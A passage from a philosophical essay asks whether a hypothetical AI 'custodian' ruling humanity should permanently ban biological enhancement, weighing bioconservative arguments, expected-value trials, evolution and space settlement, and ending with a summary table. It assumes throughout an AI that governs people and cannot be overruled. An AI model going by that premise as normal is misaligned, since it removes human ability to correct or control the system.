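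This doesn't help the bioconservatives, because by the same reasoning they can't tell Sofia that the decision spared her a harm. Without the decision, she would never have existed, so she could not have lost her humility or her sense of authorship. The custodian can't take credit for her solidarity if the non-identity problem excuses it from blame for her poor memory.

However, the custodian must keep the ban in force every day after first imposing it. If it lifted the ban when Sofia was thirty, she would be the same woman, and she could have the therapy at thirty-one. We can therefore compare the rest of her life with and without the ban. The same is true of an embryo that already exists, because a small edit to improve its memory would normally leave the same child with a better memory. So at any moment the continuing ban may be harming people who exist, or sparing them a harm if the bioconservatives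 are right, even if the original decision did neither.

This comparison has to include the shared good. When the ban ended, Sofia might gain a better memory but lose the solidarity of a society in which nobody could buy one, and she could be worse off overall. People who don't want enhancement could lose that solidarity and gain nothing. The 60 in the illustrative sum are in this position.

That leaves people not yet conceived. In discussing the non-identity problem, the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the people who would have lived instead, even though nobody is worse off than she would otherwise have been. On this principle, the ban could be bad for the world without being bad for any particular person born under it.

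But the ban would also change how many people are born. If enhancement doubled lifespans to 160 years in a stable population of 8 billion, 50 billion people would be born over 1,000 years, compared with 100 billion under the ban. People would live about 8 trillion years in total either way. Some philosophers think it is good for a person to come into existence if her life is worth living, and they could count the extra 50 billion people in favour of the ban. Others think nobody misses out by never being born, and consider only how well life goes for the people who do exist. They would count the shorter lives under the ban as a loss, unless Kass is right that people live better when they know their time is short.

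## Which enhancements, people and times the arguments cover

The custodian permanently bars everyone from every biological enhancement. A sound argument might support only part of that ban. For example, if very long lives would crowd out the young, that is a reason to limit lifespans, but not to stop a thirty-year-old from taking a pill to improve her memory.

### Therapy, vaccines and slower ageing

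The custodian allows therapy, but a ban on all biological modification would also stop vaccines and gene therapy. The leading bioconservatives don't want that. Sandel says everyone would welcome a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. Habermas, in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, compares clearly therapeutic genetic changes to the fight against epidemics. He would prefer doctors to make these changes in somatic cells, but he doesn't think a treatment is wrong just because it reaches deep into the body.

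A permanent ban that covered enhancement but not therapy would need a permanent line between the two, but ideas of health change. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. A custodian that had fixed its definition of health in 1960 might still count a drug to change someone's sexual orientation as therapy. Habermas expects citizens to keep reinterpreting the line and to debate it publicly each time lawmakers add a disorder to the list. People under the custodian could hold the same debates, but they couldn't make it adopt their conclusions.

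Bioconservatives disagree about slower ageing. Sandel thinks a drug that reversed the ordinary memory loss of old age would be partly an enhancement, because it would cure no disease, and partly a remedy, because it would restore something the person once had. Diana Schaub, a political scientist who served on the President's Council with Kass, calls ageless bodies the most difficult subject for anyone who shares the Council's doubts. People can cite love as their reason for refusing to design their children, but they need an argument for mortality to refuse a longer life.

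Some bioconservatives accept that challenge. Bailey (2011), in *The Case for Enhancing People*, quotes Kass's claim that a finite life is "a blessing for every individual, whether he knows it or not". Fukuyama, asked whether a government has the right to tell its citizens that they have to die, answered, "Absolutely." Sandel disagrees with them on this question. He asks whether 78 years happens to be the right lifespan for virtue, and whether people who think so should have preferred the 48 years of a century earlier.

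The Council conceded that for an individual considered alone, the advantages of slower ageing might outweigh the dangers. It worried more that society would have fewer openings for the young and fewer new ideas. Bailey replies that innovation has been fastest in the countries where people live longest. He also reports that nearly 18 per cent of American boys born in 1900 died before their first birthday, while today deaths don't reach that share until age 62. Much of the gain in life expectancy came from children surviving to become young adults, so it is weak evidence about a society in which people live to 160 and 60-year-olds keep their jobs for another century.

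Schaub also imagines Stalin and Hitler living forever. This is frightening under ordinary governments, but no human tyrant could seize power under a custodian.

The custodian would find it hard to forbid slower ageing while allowing every therapy. Cancer, heart disease and dementia all become more common with age, so a drug that slowed ageing might be the best protection against all three. Forbidding the drug would therefore mean withholding medicine, but allowing it might let people live far beyond the present human range.

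### Enhancing what bioconservatives value

In *Enhancing Conservatism*, Roache and Savulescu (2016) use Fukuyama's term "factor X" for everything that bioconservatives fear losing, including wisdom, dignity, humility and gratitude for what life gives us. They imagine a technology that would give people more factor X. Roache once asked Sandel whether he would object to an enhancement that safely increased people's appreciation of giftedness, and Sandel doubted that such an enhancement was possible.

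Perhaps no pill could produce a whole virtue, and Kass thinks we can't really own a change that bypasses our understanding. But a drug might remove an obstacle to a virtue. Suppose a healthy but anxious father plans every hour of his daughter's day. If a drug made him calmer, he might find it easier to let her surprise him, which is what Sandel wants parents to do. He would still have to do it himself. The custodian's ban would forbid him the drug.

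Roache and Savulescu consider two objections that bioconservatives might make even to this kind of enhancement. The first is that it might lead people to see each other as sets of capacities to upgrade. Critics of modern medicine already complain that it focuses on measurements and neglects the patient, so the worry is plausible, but only experience could show how serious it is. The second is that a trait that is good in some people might do harm if too many had it, or had too much of it. A few aggressive animals in a peaceful group do well, but if most of the group is aggressive, they mainly injure each other. Similarly, a society in which everyone was very humble might have nobody willing to say that the experts were wrong. Kass fears that popular enhancements would make people too alike, "raising the floor but greatly lowering the ceiling of human possibility".

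Roache and Savulescu conclude that neither objection supports an outright ban. If people can have too much humility, that is a reason to stop at the right amount, and some enhancements might make people more original instead of more alike. They admit that finding out could take many generations, and that by then it might be too late to go back. That is a serious problem for an ordinary government, but a custodian could try the enhancement in one region and keep it there.

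### Parents, adults and dissenters

Habermas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who saw genetic engineering as "the power of those living today over those coming after them". Parents who edit an embryo exercise this power, but an adult who has gene therapy to improve her own memory does not, unless the therapy also alters her eggs. The custodian could address that risk by allowing only treatments that don't affect eggs, or by having her freeze some eggs before treatment.

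Other arguments do apply to adults. The two lawyers who wanted the same partnership were adults, and so is someone who might lose other people's sympathy by turning down a memory pill. Sandel's argument also applies to adults, since he thinks enhancement harms the people who do the enhancing. But it isn't clear that a ban would help them much. People who share his values can mostly abstain without a ban, unless competition makes abstaining too hard, and a ban would make everyone else abstain for reasons they reject.

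The ban can't make dissenters humble, just as taking an atheist's phone every Saturday wouldn't make him keep the Sabbath. But a law that closes shops on Sundays gives everybody quiet streets, which a believer can't have if her neighbours all go shopping. Solidarity is more like the quiet streets because it also depends on what other people do. It therefore gives a better reason than humility does to restrict people who disagree, though that reason must still be weighed against what they lose.

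Kass's claim about mortality is bolder, because he thinks a finite life is good even for people who disagree. Bailey quotes a similar view from Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center for bioethics, who said leaving life extension to individual choice would be the worst way to settle it. Callahan's view makes some sense if he is thinking of the effects on the young. But to refuse a healthy woman of eighty another thirty years for her own good, we would have to be very sure she was wrong about her life, and Kass's arguments don't justify that much confidence.

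Some people would also lose more than others under the ban. If one of two healthy sisters was born with a much worse memory than the other, a moderate enhancement could make hers as good as her sister's and no better. Agar's objection to radical enhancement wouldn't apply, because plenty of people already know what it is like to have a good memory. The enhancement also wouldn't change the human range, so a custodian could preserve that range without keeping each person at her present place within it.

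### Caution and principle

If people knew exactly what enhancement would do, a reason for caution would no longer apply, but a reason of principle still would.

Roache and Savulescu compare the caution of Kass and Sandel to that of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, who thought that people should reform their institutions only with reverence for what they had inherited. He held that traditions contain the wisdom of many generations, and that a reformer is unlikely to know better. Roache and Savulescu reply that each generation adds to this wisdom, partly by changing its mind. In the early 1970s the American doctor Raymond Vande Wiele objected so strongly to IVF that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it. Ten years later he co-directed an IVF clinic. Bailey reports that assisted reproduction had produced more than 4 million children by 2011, and that one study found IVF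 families as well adjusted as others. If a custodian had permanently banned IVF in 1973, nobody would have learned how such families fare.

Caution can therefore favour a trial over a ban. Suppose a custodian rules a million people and thinks a new enhancement is 90 per cent likely to be harmful. If it is harmful, each user loses 10, and if it is good, each user gains 1. The custodian lets 1,000 volunteers try it, and offers it to everyone only if it turns out well. The expected harm is

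0.9 × 1,000 × 10 = 9,000,

and the expected benefit is

0.1 × 1,000,000 × 1 = 100,000.

The trial is worth running even though the enhancement is probably bad. But if nobody could confine the effects to the volunteers, the harm could reach the whole population. The expected harm would then be

0.9 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 9,000,000,

and the custodian should refuse. So caution counts most heavily against changes that nobody can contain or undo, such as an edit that spreads through the population. It counts less heavily for a custodian than for a government, because a custodian is much better at containing things.

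A ban that no evidence could ever lift would have to rest on principle, and many of the bioconservative arguments don't. Sandel's rests on a prediction about attitudes, and Fukuyama's warning about jealousy and love rests on a guess about side effects. Habermas's rule about consent is a principle, but his objection would no longer apply if people could painlessly undo their edits. Kass's case for mortality also rests on principle, because no discovery would make an endless life finite, but it covers only lifespan.

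In the passage that Habermas quotes, Jonas also feared that genetic design would mean "the future bondage of the living to the dead". His phrase applies equally to a permanent ban, even one that everybody had voted for.

### New surroundings

The same biological change can be an enhancement in some circumstances and therapy in others. Suppose a new virus kills half the people it infects, and the only protection is a genetic change that gives people immune defences no human has ever had. The change would still be therapy, because it would only keep people well. Preferring humanity as it is would give us no good reason to refuse it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, put the needs of persons before any partiality to our species, and here people would need the new defences to survive.

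Life away from Earth raises the same issue more gradually. Gravity on Mars is just over a third of Earth's, and far more radiation reaches the surface. Settlers might need stronger bones and better DNA repair than people need on Earth. Natural selection has already produced a similar adaptation on Earth, where many Tibetans have a gene variant that helps them live at altitudes that make other people ill. If the custodian judged health by conditions on Earth, it would forbid giving settlers these traits, and people could live on Mars only inside shelters it built for them.

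A custodian would govern a world that AI has already transformed. Danaher wanted enhancement to help people keep up with machines, but under a custodian it is too late for most of that. Some arguments for a ban would also be weaker. If nobody needs a job to live well, the lawyers have less reason to ruin their health for a partnership, though people may still compete for admiration. Sandel would rather we changed the world to suit us than changed ourselves to suit the world. Under a custodian, people can't change the most important thing about their world, so changing themselves may be the only way left to cope with it. That could be dangerous, since the easiest way to adapt to a master is to become docile. But a better memory and a longer attention span might also help people understand what the custodian was doing.

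### Evolution under a custodian

Human beings would go on evolving under the ban. Suppose people with a certain gene variant leave slightly more descendants, so that the ratio of copies of the variant to copies of the alternative grows by 1 per cent each generation. For the variant to go from 1 per cent of all copies to 99 per cent, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, or by a factor of 9,801. The number of generations *t* is given by

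1.01^*t* = 9,801,

which makes *t* about 920, or roughly 25,000 years. That is a long time, but the ban is permanent.

The custodian would influence this evolution even without editing genes. Hunger and disease once determined who lived long enough to have children. When the custodian has abolished hunger and cured most diseases, evolution will depend much more on how many children people choose to have. If a wish for large families is partly inherited, it will spread. Some harmful mutations will also become more common, because people who carry them will survive and have children, and doctors will have more to treat.

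To keep human genes exactly as they are, the custodian would have to manage them, as zoos do when they use ancestry records to decide which rare animals should breed together. It would have to decide who had children with whom, or edit embryos to remove each new mutation. It would then be making germline changes on a vast scale in order to prevent them. Habermas says nobody may treat individual people as mere specimens of the species and use them for a collective goal. He has breeding for improvement in mind, but the objection applies equally to breeding for sameness.

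The better course would be to treat disease and otherwise let evolution continue. But the custodian would then eventually rule people whose nature differed from ours, and some might be born with abilities that it forbids anyone to acquire on purpose. Sandel could accept these changes because nobody would have chosen them. Someone who wants to preserve human nature could not accept them, and would have to decide whether preventing them was worth a breeding programme.

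### If people are already enhanced

The custodian might take over after enhancement has become common. Suppose it does so in 2300, and people have been living to 150 and had excellent memories since 2100. Cohen's argument would then favour keeping these traits, which would have given people century-long friendships and great-great-grandparents they knew well.

The effect of a ban on new enhancement would then depend on the technology. If the traits were in the germline, children would inherit them. If they came from treatment after birth, the custodian would have to refuse it to every new child, and the enhanced way of life would disappear as the older people died. Cohen's view would support a ban on replacing that way of life with something new, but oppose a ban that let it die out.

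If only half the population were enhanced when the custodian arrived, a ban would keep the other half behind. If the enhancements were germline changes, the gap could last for many generations. Someone who wanted a ban to prevent a superior class would then have a reason to let everyone else catch up.

### The coverage of each argument

The entries in the table show what each argument implies if its premises are true. "Supports" means the argument gives a reason for a ban, "opposed" means it gives a reason against one, and "silent" means it gives neither. The last column covers a ban that nobody could ever review.

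| Argument | Therapy | Moderate enhancement | Radical enhancement | Adult self-modification | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Giftedness** (Sandel) | Opposed: healing lets natural gifts flourish | Supports: it can spread a habit of mastery | Supports: less is left to chance | Supports: the enhancer loses humility | Silent: evidence could refute the prediction |
| **Solidarity** (Sandel) | Opposed: the sick are among those it should help | Supports: people may blame those who go without | Supports: the same blame, with a wider gap | Supports: refusing is the adult's own choice | Silent: it depends on how people behave |
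| **Equal worth** (Fukuyama) | Silent: it restores what is typical | Silent: people already vary this much | Supports: it might destroy Factor X | Silent on drugs: they leave genes alone | Supports: rights always need a basis |
| **Effort and achievement** (Kass) | Silent: health isn't an achievement | Supports if it replaces effort | Supports if it replaces effort | Supports: the lost achievement is her own | Supports: a shortcut remains a shortcut |
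| **Equal status** (Annas and colleagues) | Silent: health creates no superior group | Silent: the gaps are familiar ones | Supports: a superior group might oppress others | Supports if radical: enhanced adults could oppress others too | Opposed: humanity should be able to reconsider |
| **The race for position** | Opposed: health is good whatever others have | Supports if the gain is only positional | Supports if the gain is only positional | Supports: both lawyers prefer a rule | Silent: the race may end |
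| **Authorship** (Habermas) | Opposed: doctors can presume consent | Supports for children: they can't consent | Supports for children: they can't consent | Opposed: the decision is her own | Silent: edits may become reversible |
| **Human standards** (Agar) | Opposed: illness keeps people from human goods | Opposed: it can improve activities we value | Supports: it gives up goods we can appreciate | Supports only if radical | Silent: gradual steps may change what people can imagine |
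| **Mortality** (Kass) | Silent: patients still die eventually | Silent: life stays short | Supports for lifespan only | Supports if she would live far longer | Supports: no discovery makes endless life finite |
| **Existing value** (Cohen) | Opposed: it preserves people we cherish | Silent: the same people remain | Supports if sudden: it may break our shared history | Silent unless she changes beyond recognition | Silent: people come to cherish new things |
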